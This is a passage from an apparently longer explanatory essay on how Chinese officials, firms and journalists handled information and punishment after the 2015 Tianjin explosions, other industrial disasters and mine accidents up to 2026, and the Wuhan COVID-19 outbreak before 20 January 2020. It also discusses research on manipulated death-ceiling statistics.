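Shanghai Daily's *Websites punished for spreading rumors about Tianjin blasts* lists wild rumours that at least 1,000 people had died and that looters had emptied shopping malls. Another rumour, that sodium cyanide was leaking into the city's sewers, was partly right. The State Council investigators found that most of the contaminated run-off had entered underground pipes around the site, and that cyanide had polluted water up to about 2.3 kilometres away. They also found toxic gases above the permitted limit as far as 5 kilometres from the explosion, but reported no poisonings.

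### What reporters still published

Chinese journalists nevertheless uncovered most of the main facts within five days. "Let the bans race against the truth!" one of them said. Caixin used company registration records to identify Ruihai's directors on 13 August. Netease, an internet company, showed within 17 hours that three housing complexes with more than 5,600 families stood inside the 1,000-metre limit. On 15 August the *Southern Metropolis Daily* compared the 10 tonnes of sodium cyanide in Ruihai's environmental assessment with the estimated 700 tonnes at the site. *Caijing*, another business magazine, revealed on 16 August that the son of the former port police chief was a hidden shareholder. *The Beijing News* printed 43 full pages on the disaster in a week.

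Censors deleted only some of this work. They removed a *Southern Weekly* report that firefighters had gone in without knowing about the chemicals, and an early piece in which *The Beijing News* asked why so many rescuers were missing. China Media Project found several exposés of Ruihai's owners and permits still online on 20 August.

Censors controlled coverage of the explosion far less tightly than they had in June 2015, when a cruise ship capsized on the Yangtze and more than 400 people died. Both disasters were impossible to hide, so visibility alone cannot explain the difference. Qian Gang, the director of China Media Project, points out that Tianjin is close to Beijing, so large numbers of reporters arrived before local officials could stop them. On 14 August the *People's Daily* also printed a statement by the premier, Li Keqiang, calling for information to be released openly, which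 he had not done after the ship sank. Qian thought the search for culprits suited the senior leaders too. If so, reporters had more freedom because their stories implicated a company and local officials.

Li reached the site on 16 August, almost four days after the explosion. The next day a new order required news organisations to withdraw all their reporters from Tianjin.

### Command and inquiry

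China's central leaders knew about the Tianjin explosion within hours, whereas they issued their first explicit directive on SARS more than four months after the first known case. Guo Shengkun, a state councillor and the minister of public security, left for the port with a State Council work team in the early hours of 13 August and stayed until the 19th. Xi Jinping issued two written instructions and chaired a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on the rescue. Tianjin kept direct command, and Huang Xingguo, its mayor and acting party secretary, ran the emergency headquarters. He could draw on more than 16,000 people, including about 4,600 soldiers and armed police, and fire crews with chemical expertise came from eight other provinces and cities. Responders had cleared the site by 13 September.

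The city also organised 1,025 officials into 205 teams to deal with the families of the dead, missing and badly injured. The investigators listed the absence of serious unrest as one of the response's successes.

The inquiry began on 18 August under Yang Huanning, the executive vice-minister of public security. His team included the transport ministry and the Tianjin city government, and it recommended punishing officials from both. By the time the team reported, Yang had also become head of the State Administration of Work Safety, one of the agencies it told to learn from its mistakes. Even so, the findings on the permits are detailed and damaging, and they match much of what reporters had found independently. The team was much gentler about the handling of information, which it called insufficiently prompt and effective. It faulted individual officials over permits, planning and inspections,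 but not over what they had told the public.

### Who was punished

The inquiry found fault with 172 people. Police and prosecutors had already taken criminal measures against 49 of them. Of the 49, 13 worked or had worked for Ruihai, 11 were consultants and 25 were officials or managers of the state-owned port company. The last group included the head of Tianjin's transport commission, the president of the port company, the chief of the port police and a deputy head of Tianjin customs. In November 2016 courts in Tianjin convicted all 49. Yu received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which in China usually becomes life imprisonment, and the officials received three to seven years in prison.

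The other 123 people, who are the ones counted in the title of The Diplomat's *China Finds 123 People Responsible for Fatal Tianjin Explosions* (2016), faced milder penalties than the 49. The State Council team proposed formal discipline for 74 of the 123 and a warning talk or criticism for 48. The remaining person had died during the inquiry. Only 21 of the 74 were to lose their posts. The five most senior were a vice-minister of transport, a deputy head of the national customs service, two vice-mayors of Tianjin and the party secretary of the port district. Four of them received reprimands, and the fifth was demoted in grade but kept his position. No one as senior as the minister and the mayor dismissed over SARS lost a post on this inquiry's recommendation.

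Two higher-ranking officials were also convicted, but of corruption. Yang Dongliang, the national work-safety chief, had been a vice-mayor of Tianjin until 2012. The party announced an investigation of him six days after the explosion, and in 2017 a court sentenced him to 15 years for taking bribes and other corruption. The inquiry's report does not mention him. Huang Xingguo, who had run the rescue, kept his job for another year. The party placed him under investigation in September 2016, and in 2017 a court sentenced him to 12 years for bribery.

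The timing of Yang's case strongly suggests that the explosion prompted or hastened it, but Huang's case came so late that any link is only a guess. Counting either man among those punished for the disaster would considerably overstate how harsh the penalties were.

### What changed afterwards

Within days, the government ordered nationwide inspections of sites that held similar chemicals. It also publicised rules that made the people in charge of chemical sites accountable for safety failures. However, these rules had officially been in force since 9 August, three days before the explosion, according to JURIST's *China opens investigation into Tianjin explosion* (2015).

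The inquiry recommended more substantial reforms, including that local governments take over port police and fire brigades and that one agency have overall charge of chemical safety. It also proposed banning organisations linked to a regulator from selling assessments to firms seeking that regulator's approval. A national database would track dangerous chemicals from production to disposal and share the information with regulators and fire crews. The database would have addressed the failure on the night of the fire, much as the direct reporting system addressed one that SARS exposed. Part of the reorganisation came in 2018, when the new Ministry of Emergency Management absorbed the work-safety administration and the fire service.

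New rules could have only a limited effect, because Ruihai had broken existing rules. The 1,000-metre limit, the ban on storing ammonium nitrate and the licence requirement were all in force before it opened. The investigators also found gaps in the law and thought the penalties too light to deter anyone. The largest fine Ruihai could face under the work-safety law was 20 million yuan, about 0.3% of the verified losses. But the harder problem was that local governments cared more about growth than safety, as the investigators wrote. Official figures showed the port handling 18% more cargo in the first half of 2016 than a year earlier. In March 2019 a chemical plant exploded in Jiangsu province and killed 78 people, after inspectors had repeatedly found hazards there.

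## Other industrial disasters: tainted milk, a train crash, a chemical plant and coal mines

SARS and Tianjin could be a misleading guide to normal practice, because people remember disasters that were unusually large or badly hidden. Three other well-known cases had different causes, and a different body held the crucial information in each. A dairy company and a city government hid contaminated baby milk in 2008, two trains collided in 2011 on a railway run by a central ministry, and a chemical firm concealed the waste that exploded in 2019. Statistics on workplace deaths cover far more accidents, and two explosions in May 2026 show how the authorities behave now.

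### Tainted milk, 2008

Sanlu, a dairy company in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province, was one of China's biggest makers of infant formula. The New Zealand dairy cooperative Fonterra owned 43% of it. Some of Sanlu's suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, a chemical used in plastics. Melamine contains a lot of nitrogen, and the standard protein test measured only nitrogen, so the diluted milk passed. The melamine caused kidney stones in babies.

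Parents started complaining to Sanlu in December 2007. In July 2008 doctors in Gansu province reported a cluster of infants with kidney stones to the provincial health department. The direct reporting system built after SARS did not apply, because it covered infectious diseases. By 1 August Sanlu had laboratory results showing melamine in its powder. It told the Shijiazhuang government the next day, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened, and asked the city to help manage the media. The city waited 38 days before it informed the province. Sanlu quietly withdrew some stock from shops but kept selling. A court later found that it sold more than 800 tonnes of contaminated powder between 2 August and 12 September.

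Both the firm and the city concealed the contamination. Foreigners helped to end the concealment, as they had with SARS. Fonterra's directors on the Sanlu board learned of the results on 2 August, and the news eventually reached New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark. On 8 September she ordered her officials to bypass the local authorities and inform Beijing. Shijiazhuang reported to the province the next day. On 11 September Jian Guangzhou, a reporter at a Shanghai newspaper, became the first journalist to name Sanlu in print, and the company announced a recall that evening. An editor at *Southern Weekly* later wrote that his paper had known about the sick babies since July but could not publish because of the Olympics.

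The central government moved quickly after that. On 13 September the State Council declared its highest level of food-safety emergency and set up a leading group under the health ministry. Three days later national inspectors reported melamine in products from 22 of the 109 companies they had tested. The health ministry eventually counted about 294,000 sick infants and could not rule out the milk as the cause of six deaths.

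Shijiazhuang's mayor and party secretary lost their posts. Li Changjiang, who headed the national quality-inspection agency and had the rank of minister, resigned on 22 September. By the end of 2009 he was a deputy head of the national campaign against pornography. Sanlu's chairwoman, Tian Wenhua, received a life sentence, and two men who had made or sold the adulterants were executed. Zhao Lianhai, the father of one of the sick children, organised other parents to seek compensation, and in 2010 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for disturbing public order.

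A new food-safety law took effect in June 2009. It abolished the exemption from government inspection that reputable food companies, including Sanlu, had enjoyed.

### The Wenzhou train crash, 2011

On the evening of 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province. Four carriages fell off the viaduct, and 40 people died. High-speed rail was a source of national pride, and the Beijing-Shanghai line had opened three weeks earlier. The Ministry of Railways built the lines, ran the trains and supervised their safety.

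Lightning had blown a fuse in the signalling equipment. Railway signals are supposed to turn red when something breaks, but this equipment kept repeating the last reading from before the fault, so it showed the track as clear while a train was standing on it. Station staff noticed a problem about 50 minutes before the collision. The State Council's inquiry found that the equipment had a serious design flaw and that the ministry had allowed it into service without proper checks.

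Passengers were posting from the wreck within minutes, so the ministry could not hide the crash, but people became suspicious of how it handled the evidence. The next day crews broke up some of the wreckage and buried it beside the track. The ministry's spokesman, Wang Yongping, said this was to firm up the muddy ground for rescue equipment, and added that he believed the explanation whether or not the reporters did. About 21 hours after the crash, workers clearing a carriage found a two-year-old girl alive. Trains were running again on 25 July, and many people concluded that the ministry had cared more about reopening the line than about searching the wreckage.

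Chinese newspapers criticised the ministry for almost a week. On the evening of 29 July, propaganda officials ordered them to cut back their coverage, and several papers had to pull finished pages.

Vice-premier Zhang Dejiang went to Wenzhou the day after the crash to oversee the response, and Premier Wen Jiabao visited on 28 July. The State Council made a vice-minister of railways a deputy head of the inquiry, but removed him in August after public criticism. It made no such concession after the Tianjin explosions four years later. The Wenzhou inquiry team missed its September deadline and published its report on 28 December.

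The report held 54 people responsible. The most senior was Liu Zhijun, the former railways minister, who had been in custody for corruption since February. His successor kept the post. Three managers of the Shanghai railway bureau, which ran that part of the line, had lost their jobs within a day of the crash, before anyone had established its cause.

The government lowered the top speeds of its trains and suspended approvals for new railway projects. In March 2013 it abolished the railway ministry, giving train operations to a state company and safety supervision to a separate regulator. The crash was probably only one reason, since the ministry's huge debts and corruption were also major factors. Still, the reform removed the conflict of interest that the crash had exposed.

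### The Xiangshui explosion, 2019

On 21 March 2019, Tianjiayi Chemical's factory in Xiangshui county, Jiangsu province, exploded. The explosion killed 78 people, seriously injured 76 and caused direct losses of nearly 2 billion yuan. The factory produced waste that heats up as it slowly decomposes. The State Council's inquiry found that the company had illegally stored this waste for years and hidden it from regulators. It also found that consultants had supplied false assessments, as consultants had for Ruihai in Tianjin.

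Local people already distrusted the chemical park where the factory stood. An explosion at another plant there had killed eight workers in 2007. One night in February 2011, thousands of residents fled after a rumour of a new leak, and four of them died in traffic accidents.

Xi Jinping was visiting Europe when the 2019 explosion happened and sent instructions from there. State councillor Wang Yong, who ranked below a vice-premier, led the central team to the site. By the time the inquiry reported in November, police had taken criminal measures against 44 people from the company and its consultants, and the authorities had disciplined 61 officials. A year later courts convicted 53 people. Jiangsu's party secretary and governor stayed in office.

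The policy response was much broader than the punishment. Two weeks after the explosion, the city of Yancheng, which administers Xiangshui, decided to close the whole park. Jiangsu then drafted a plan to cut its chemical parks from 50 to about 20 and its chemical producers to no more than 1,000 by 2022. Closures on that scale remove some dangerous plants, but they don't distinguish well between careful and careless firms. Any company in the park that had reported its hazards honestly lost its site too.

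### What officials do with the death count

Even with three more disasters, the sample is small and hand-picked. Ordinary accidents are far more numerous, and a policy that began in 2004 lets researchers look for signs that officials adjust the figures. The American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017) explains that years of increasingly severe accidents had alarmed the government, which then set safety targets known as "death ceilings".

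Each province received a limit for each category of accidental death, and exceeding a limit hurt its officials' chances of promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the effects of these limits in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017).

The test depends on death totals close to the limit. Suppose a province reports D deaths in a category whose ceiling is C, so that D/C is 1 when the province exactly meets its limit. If C is 100, a province gets in trouble for reporting 101 deaths but not for reporting 99, although its workplaces are almost equally dangerous in either case. Luck plays a large part in accidents, so over many provinces and years, totals just above the ceiling should be about as common as totals just below it. If officials adjust the count, there will be too many totals just below the ceiling and too few just above.

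Fisman and Wang found a sharp break of this kind at the ceiling in every category they examined. They call it "suggestive of manipulation", which is a fair description, because officials can reach 99 in several ways:

- They can hide a death.
- They can record it in another category or push it into the next year.
- They can use the rules on counting. The State Council's 2007 accident regulation requires updates to a death toll for 30 days after most accidents, so a worker who dies on day 31 need not appear in it.
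- They can prevent the death, for example by closing mines in December when the total is close to the limit.

Safer mines were the aim of the policy, and they could also produce some bunching near the limit. But a province that only becomes more careful can't control its final total to within one or two deaths. The sharp break therefore suggests adjusted figures more than safer mines, at least for some of the provinces near the limit.

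The method can't identify which provinces cheated or how many deaths they hid in total. It also misses any falsification that doesn't depend on the ceiling. If every province left out a tenth of its deaths every year, the distribution would stay smooth and the method would not detect the omission.

Some provinces also gave their city officials safety incentives, and reported deaths fell more in those provinces. Fisman and Wang interpret this as a sign that incentives work better when they apply at several levels of government. But the incentives also gave city officials more reason to hide deaths, and the reported totals alone can't show how much of the drop was real. Fisman and Wang also checked whether provinces exaggerated deaths to get a more generous limit the next year, which could have worked because the central government set each year's ceiling partly on the previous year's deaths.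 They found no evidence that any did.

Individual cases show that some people hide deaths for years. In October 2026 a court in Shanxi, a coal and iron province in northern China, jailed 41 people connected with the iron-ore company Jingcheng Mining. The court counted 48 accidents and 54 deaths between 2006 and 2022, according to *山西矿企瞒报事故致矿工死亡 涉案41人获刑* in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao. The two mine owners had paid officials more than 11 million yuan in bribes. An earlier provincial investigation had counted 43 deaths and found that the company had covered up all of them. According to Shine's *Mining company shut down for covering up accidents and deaths*, the company silenced families with threats and large payments, and local regulators failed to notice.

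Nearly all of the accidents at Jingcheng killed one person each. Paying off one family is much easier than hiding an explosion, so small accidents are probably undercounted more than large ones. But officials have also falsified the death toll of a disaster too large to hide. After the July 2021 floods in Zhengzhou, a State Council inquiry found that local authorities had at various stages concealed 139 of the city's 380 dead and missing.

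### Connected firms

Ruihai's owners used their connections to get permits, and other evidence suggests this problem was not unique to Tianjin. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang compared deaths at Chinese companies with and without political ties. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had held a high-level government post.

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, a summary published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that politically connected companies had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees between 2008 and 2013, 3.5 times the rate of 0.024 at other companies. In the study's preferred estimates, the rate at connected companies is two to three times as high, depending on the sample.

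The companies were all industrial firms listed on the stock market, so the finding may not hold for small private firms like Ruihai. It is also a correlation, and a company in a dangerous business might hire a former official because it expects trouble with regulators. If connections also make it easier to hide deaths, though, the real gap is wider than the measured one.

Fisman and Wang found that after fatal accidents, the share prices of connected companies fell and their well-connected executives tended to leave. They conclude that connections probably help companies avoid expensive safety measures, but give less protection once people have died. The same was true of Ruihai's Yu Xuewei.

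The state company behind the Kaixian gas blowout got lenient treatment without needing to hire former officials. Suttmeier notes that the government never made it carry out a compulsory safety and environmental assessment, which would have cost US$200,000 to US$300,000. Officials also did not enforce the zone around the well where nobody was supposed to live.

### Accidents in 2025 and 2026

The authorities also punish large numbers of people over accidents that few foreigners hear about. In January 2026 a tank of hot water and steam exploded at a steelworks in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, killing ten people. Workers had found a leak about 90 minutes earlier, but nobody took effective action. Investigators held 62 people accountable, according to Global Times' *62 held accountable as investigations reveal cause*. After a coal-mine accident killed seven people in Yunnan province in December 2025,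 investigators recommended penalties for 40 people, 20 of whom faced party or administrative discipline, according to Zaobao. These smaller accidents led to far more penalties per death than the Tianjin disaster, where the inquiry found fault with roughly one person for each death. Officials therefore have good reason to fear having even a modest accident on their record.

Investigations can also be too slow to prevent the next accident. On 16 June 2025, a worker at a fireworks factory in Linli county, Hunan province, overturned an electric tricycle carrying 500 kg of explosive pellets, and the explosion killed nine people. The province released its findings on 8 October 2026, almost 16 months later, according to Xinhua's *32 public officials punished over deadly fireworks blast in central China's Hunan* (2026). The 2007 regulation allows far less time for an inquiry, though the investigators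 may have finished well before publication. They concluded that local governments had put output ahead of safety and had sometimes ignored violations they could see, according to Zaobao's *湖南烟花爆炸事故调查报告出炉 32公职人员被追责问责*. Some of the punished officials worked for the emergency bureau of Liuyang, a city elsewhere in Hunan.

By then Liuyang had had a much worse explosion of its own. Liang (2026), *China investigates 3 more officials over fireworks factory blast that killed 37*, reports that a blast at the city's Huasheng fireworks factory on 4 May 2026 killed 37 people, up from an early count of 26. Liuyang makes about 60% of the fireworks sold in China. Officials suspended work at all of its fireworks plants, and Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing took charge of the response the next day, according to Reuters' *China to probe deadly fireworks factory blast*. The mayor of Changsha, the provincial capital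 that administers Liuyang, apologised at a press conference that day, saying officials were "deeply grieved and filled with remorse", according to Xinhua's *Death toll rises to 26 in central China fireworks plant explosion* (2026).

Eighteen days after the Liuyang explosion, gas exploded in the Liushenyu coal mine in Qinyuan county, Shanxi, with 247 people underground. It was China's deadliest mining accident since 2009. The first figures were badly wrong. At 6 a.m. the next day, local authorities had counted eight dead and 38 trapped, according to Xinhua's *Death toll rises to 8 in north China's coal mine accident* (2026). The death count later reached 90 before officials reduced it to 82, with two people missing, according to National Herald's *China detains officials after coal mine tragedy; Xi urges stronger safety inspections*.

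The county head blamed the company, which had not kept track of who was in the mine, and much of the evidence supports him. A board at the entrance listed only 124 people. Xinhua reporters found that the company kept two sets of maps and two monitoring systems so that it could mine coal in secret (HK01, *山西煤礦爆炸釀82死 調查揭「陰陽圖紙、通報人數不準」等黑幕*, 2026). It disguised the entrances to the hidden tunnels with doors of wire mesh and sacking, sprayed to look like rock. When inspectors came, someone at the surface warned the miners to shut the doors. Another 103 people were working without the cards that would have shown rescuers where they were, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*17年來最慘重！山西礦災造成82死128傷 應急管理系統3負責人遭審查*). Rescuers had to search the tunnels one by one.

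As in Tianjin, most of the concealment took place before the explosion, but regulators had some warning. They had fined the mine in 2025 for a hidden coal face and stationed safety supervisors at the company. In January 2026 the province still put the mine in the second-best of its four safety categories.

Zhang Guoqing reached Shanxi the day after the explosion. Xinhua's *China vows thorough probe, strict accountability after coal mine explosion* (2026) reports that he ordered local officials to verify the number of missing and publish information promptly. The State Council formed an inquiry under the Ministry of Emergency Management. Xinhua's *China's State Council sets up team to investigate Shanxi coal mine explosion* (2026) lists among its members the Shanxi government and the national mine regulator, two of the bodies whose conduct the inquiry had to judge.

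The party began investigating officials before the inquiry released its findings. It placed Qinyuan's party secretary under investigation 11 days after the explosion, three county emergency officials on 7 June, and Zhang Heping, deputy head of the provincial emergency department, on 10 June. Xinhua's *Emergency official under investigation after fatal north China coal mine explosion* (2026) explicitly links Zhang's case to the disaster, whereas the party never publicly connected its 2015 corruption case against the national work-safety chief to the Tianjin disaster. ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) reports that the region's top mine-safety official came under investigation in July. The party acted quickly, but the officials named by then were all provincial or local.

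The handling of Liushenyu closely fits the older cases in other ways. A nationwide review of mines followed within days, and inspectors in Shanxi were strict enough to affect the country's coal supply. The province's output fell by more than 100 million tonnes between June and August, according to Zaobao's *山西煤矿爆炸后煤炭减产1亿吨 卢东亮表示将加速扭转下滑趋势*. Shanxi normally produces about 1.3 billion tonnes a year, so it lost roughly 30% of its usual output for those three months, and coal prices rose. On 26 September the governor, Lu Dongliang, told officials to get mines back to full output as quickly as safety allowed.

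## COVID-19 in Wuhan: the weeks before 20 January 2020

The virus that causes COVID-19 is a close relative of the SARS virus. Doctors first identified the disease in December 2019 in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province and a transport hub of more than 11 million people. In official records the first patient fell ill on 8 December, though other Chinese data put the earliest symptoms on 1 December or 17 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). On 20 January 2020, 43 days after the official first case, the authorities told the public that the disease was spreading from person to person.

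Guangdong had taken twice as long to give the public any figures on SARS. But hospitals could now alert Beijing through the direct reporting system, which had worked well in smaller outbreaks, including bird flu in 2013. Gao Fu, director of the national disease-control centre, said in a 2019 speech that there would never be another incident like SARS, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald.

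### What doctors and laboratories knew in December

On 24 December doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent lung fluid from a 65-year-old patient to Vision Medicals, a private laboratory in Guangzhou that could test one sample for most known microbes. A researcher there saw the danger while checking results on the morning of 26 December, according to AllSides' *As the pandemic exploded, a researcher saw the danger* (2022). The next day the laboratory phoned the hospital to say it had found a new coronavirus.

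Another Wuhan hospital had sent a sample to a larger company, BGI Genomics, which finished sequencing the virus by 29 December. A source at BGI later said the company missed the significance of the result because it didn't know that several people were ill. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) found that laboratory results from December had entered the disease-control system without triggering a response.

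On 27 December Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist at a third hospital, told her superiors that three members of one family had the same unexplained pneumonia. Without relying on laboratory tests, she reasoned that they were unlikely to have fallen ill together unless the disease was infectious. This didn't prove that it spread between people, because a family can also share a source of infection. But her hospital passed the report to the district's disease-control centre, and by Swaine's account probably to the city and the province as well, 24 days before officials confirmed such spread.

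Yuen Kwok-yung, a microbiologist in Hong Kong, told Caixin (2020) that mainland researchers had shared their suspicions of a SARS-like virus with him in late December. He helped prompt Hong Kong's government to start its epidemic response on 4 January.

### The leak of 30 December

At 15:10 on 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia cases linked to the city's Huanan seafood market and asked for their figures by 16:00. It sent a second notice at 18:50. Someone posted each notice online within 12 minutes.

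According to The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020), Gao learned of the outbreak that evening when he noticed the documents while looking through group chats. He phoned the head of Wuhan's disease-control centre, heard that the number of cases was well above the threshold for reporting, and alerted the National Health Commission, the ministry that oversees Gao's centre. Much of this account comes from Hua Sheng, an economist who has defended Gao's centre, and Gao declined to answer the New York Times's questions. But it fits the centre's announcements, in which the centre said it "learned of" the outbreak and never said that Wuhan had reported it.

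The rest of the world also learned of the outbreak through the leak. On the morning of 31 December, a Chinese business reporter phoned the city's health hotline, which confirmed the notices were real. ProMED (2019), a US-based service that collects early reports of outbreaks, posted a translation of the resulting article. The WHO saw the post and asked China to verify it. At 13:38, Wuhan published its first statement, reporting 27 cases. National officials later said they had ordered the city to issue it.

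### Why the reporting system did not work

The rules required a hospital with a case of unexplained pneumonia to convene its experts within 12 hours and, if they still had no diagnosis, to enter the case in the network immediately. Local disease-control offices in Wuhan had counted 25 such cases by 30 December, but the first entries appeared only on 3 January.

Some of the causes were mundane. Wei Peng, a doctor at a Wuhan fever clinic, had never heard of the system and said he wouldn't have used it anyway. "There is no gain for you if you report," he told the South China Morning Post in *Why did China’s multimillion-dollar early warning system fail?* Other doctors didn't know how to enter an illness that wasn't on the standard list, although the system had a category for pneumonia of unknown cause. Hospitals were also busy with influenza. Hubei had about 20 times as many flu cases in December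 as a year earlier, according to leaked provincial documents in KSL NewsRadio's *The Wuhan files*. The documents don't connect the two outbreaks, but so much flu may well have made a few unusual pneumonia cases harder to notice.

These explanations don't account for the doctors who did notice and phoned their local disease-control centres. Hospitals had got into the habit of asking the local health authorities before reporting anything troublesome, to avoid embarrassing local leaders. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the New York Times that the local health administration "clearly made a choice not to use the reporting system" and was trying to solve the problem within the province.

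After the leak, officials added the approval stages that the network was supposed to remove. On 3 January a district official told the doctor in charge of infection reports at Wuhan Central Hospital that this was a special disease and that the hospital should report it only after superiors gave notice. Experts at the hospital, district, city and provincial levels each had to examine a suspected case before it could count as confirmed.

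The national disease-control centre could do little about this. Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist famous for his work on SARS, complained in February that the centre was only a "technical department" that could not report directly to the central government or warn the public.

### How the count stayed at 41

On 3 January Wuhan's health commission also began to use narrow criteria for confirming a case. A patient had to have visited the market or had close contact with someone who had. This excluded patients who could name no link to the market, such as someone who caught the virus from a stranger on a bus, even though those patients could have shown that the disease was spreading through the city. According to the Associated Press' *China didn’t warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days*, a confirmed case also required a positive test and a sample that a laboratory in Beijing had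 sequenced.

The city reported 59 cases of unexplained pneumonia on 5 January. It published no updates until its annual legislative session ended on the 10th. The next day it announced 41 cases of the new coronavirus and no new infections since 3 January. Part of this drop may reflect a change in who was counted, since the 59 were patients with certain symptoms and the 41 had a diagnosis. But the total stayed at 41 until 16 January, while Hubei's provincial legislature was meeting in Wuhan. The city announced four more cases after that session closed on the 17th.

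The national centre's internal bulletins recorded no new cases in this period either. The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report them or national officials had failed to record them. The bulletins also omitted six cases outside Wuhan, all in one family in Shenzhen, Guangdong. Yuen's team confirmed the virus in them on 12 January, and he says he informed disease-control centres at every level.

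### Li Wenliang and the orders to laboratories

On the afternoon of 30 December, Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report on another pneumonia patient. It wrongly identified the virus as SARS, when the patient had the new coronavirus. She reported the result inside the hospital, circled the finding in red and sent a picture of it to colleagues. The picture soon reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital who did not know her. At 17:43 he told a private chat group of former classmates that there were seven confirmed SARS cases from the market.

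On 1 January Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors", and national television repeated the warning. It is unclear whether Li was one of the eight. The next morning a senior official at the hospital rebuked Ai and told her not to discuss the pneumonia with anyone, including her husband. Li had misidentified the virus but was right that it was dangerous. On 3 January the police made him sign a letter saying that he had made a false statement and severely disturbed social order.

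Punishing Li could discourage other doctors from reporting what they saw next, and Yang described it as the intimidation of an entire profession. It could not keep the outbreak secret, because by then the city's notices were all over the internet. Li went into hospital with COVID-19 symptoms on 12 January, while the city was still denying that any medical worker had caught the disease. He died on 7 February, aged 33. After a public outcry, the authorities cleared his name and honoured him as a martyr.

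Officials also pressured laboratories. Hubei's health commission reportedly told genomics companies on 1 January to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy existing ones. On 3 January the National Health Commission ordered laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them to the government, and forbade anyone to publish research on the virus, according to a copy of the order seen by The Wall Street Journal (2020). On orders from Beijing, the head of Guangdong's health commission led a team to Vision Medicals to seize its sample, according to a second New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Deccan Herald.

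Swaine thinks the officials wanted only laboratories with full safety facilities to test the virus, a reasonable precaution because an unknown virus is dangerous to handle. But safety doesn't explain the ban on publishing. The Wall Street Journal found that staff at the national disease-control centre thought it essential to inform the public quickly, but the commission above them disagreed.

According to Undark, the order put Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai who also worked for the disease-control centre, in a difficult position. His team sequenced the virus on 5 January and told the authorities. On 11 January an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, put the sequence online for them so that laboratories everywhere could design tests. The national centre had completed its own sequence by 7 January but released it only after Zhang's team had published theirs. The day after Holmes posted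 the sequence, Shanghai's health commission closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" and gave no reason.

### What changed the official position

Experts from Beijing had been in Wuhan since 31 December. The first two teams found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people, partly because they looked for severe pneumonia in people who had been to the market. Local officials also reassured them. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist who had lectured the leadership during SARS, heard on a visit on 9 January that the illness was much like seasonal flu and that hundreds of close contacts had stayed well. But more than half a dozen doctors and nurses had caught the virus by the time the second team was in the city. That team's leader, Wang Guangfa, wrote in March that he had always suspected the disease spread between people. He also said that groups, not individuals, made the judgments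 about the epidemic, which may explain why the public had not heard this suspicion.

Beijing became alarmed only after Thailand confirmed on 13 January that a traveller from Wuhan had the virus. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a leaked memo, Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS, said that clusters of cases suggested human-to-human transmission was possible, and told every locality to prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January the disease-control centre internally moved to its highest level of emergency. Provinces received 63 pages of instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed". Also on 15 January, Li Qun, the head of the centre's emergency office, told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low.

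On the evening of 18 January the commission sent a more senior group of six to Wuhan, led by Zhong Nanshan. They left the city at 17:00 the next day, convinced that the virus had taken hold. They are unlikely to have learned much in less than 24 hours that Wuhan's doctors didn't already know. But Zhong had heard from former students working in the city, so he did not have to rely on the official briefing. The evidence was also becoming harder to dismiss. After the teleconference, officials had distributed test kits and relaxed the criteria for a case, and Wuhan's daily count of new cases rose from four to 17 and then 136.

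The group's access to the leadership probably mattered most. On 20 January its members reported to Vice-premier Sun Chunlan and then to a State Council meeting under Premier Li Keqiang, so no officials in between could soften their findings. That evening Zhong confirmed on television that the virus spread between people and had infected medical staff. Xi Jinping made his first public comment on the outbreak the same day.

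Xi had apparently known of the outbreak for some time. In a speech the party published in February, he said that at a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on 7 January he had asked for measures to control the virus. Reports of the meeting from that time do not mention the virus, and the party has not released his exact words. Either Xi knew about the outbreak 13 days before he said anything in public, or he later exaggerated how early he had taken charge. Swaine thinks the party stressed the date partly to deflect criticism from Xi.

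### Concealment or caution

Shangguan, Wang and Sun (2020) argue in *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* that the health commissions of Hubei and other provinces deliberately concealed cases and misled the national commission. They cite an outside estimate that 1,723 people in Wuhan had the virus by 12 January, when the official figure was 41. They also consider it impossible for the virus to have reached Thailand before the provinces next to Hubei.

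This proves that the official figures were wrong, but not that officials in those provinces knew it. Before mid-January they had no test kits from Beijing, so they could honestly report no cases. The evidence against Wuhan's officials is much stronger, because they told doctors to hold back reports on patients already in their wards.

Swaine found no proof that anyone covered up an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious. He points to strict diagnostic criteria, layers of approval and a reluctance to disrupt the Spring Festival, China's biggest holiday, without firm evidence. He also thinks the panic over SARS had taught officials to release only what experts had agreed on. The first death came only around 11 January, which may have made caution seem reasonable. Shao Yiming, a virologist at the national disease-control centre, told Caixin that Wuhan's leaders seem to have expected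 the outbreak to die out as bird flu had. But Swaine also gives the central government's National Health Commission part of the blame because it repeated Wuhan's optimistic statements.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Officials can conceal 25 cases of a disease without knowing that it will cause a pandemic. Wuhan's officials concealed known cases by keeping them out of the network. Central health officials also concealed information from 14 to 20 January, when they prepared for a pandemic in private and played down the risk in public. However, the memo is not the proof Swaine was looking for, because Ma described human transmission only as possible.

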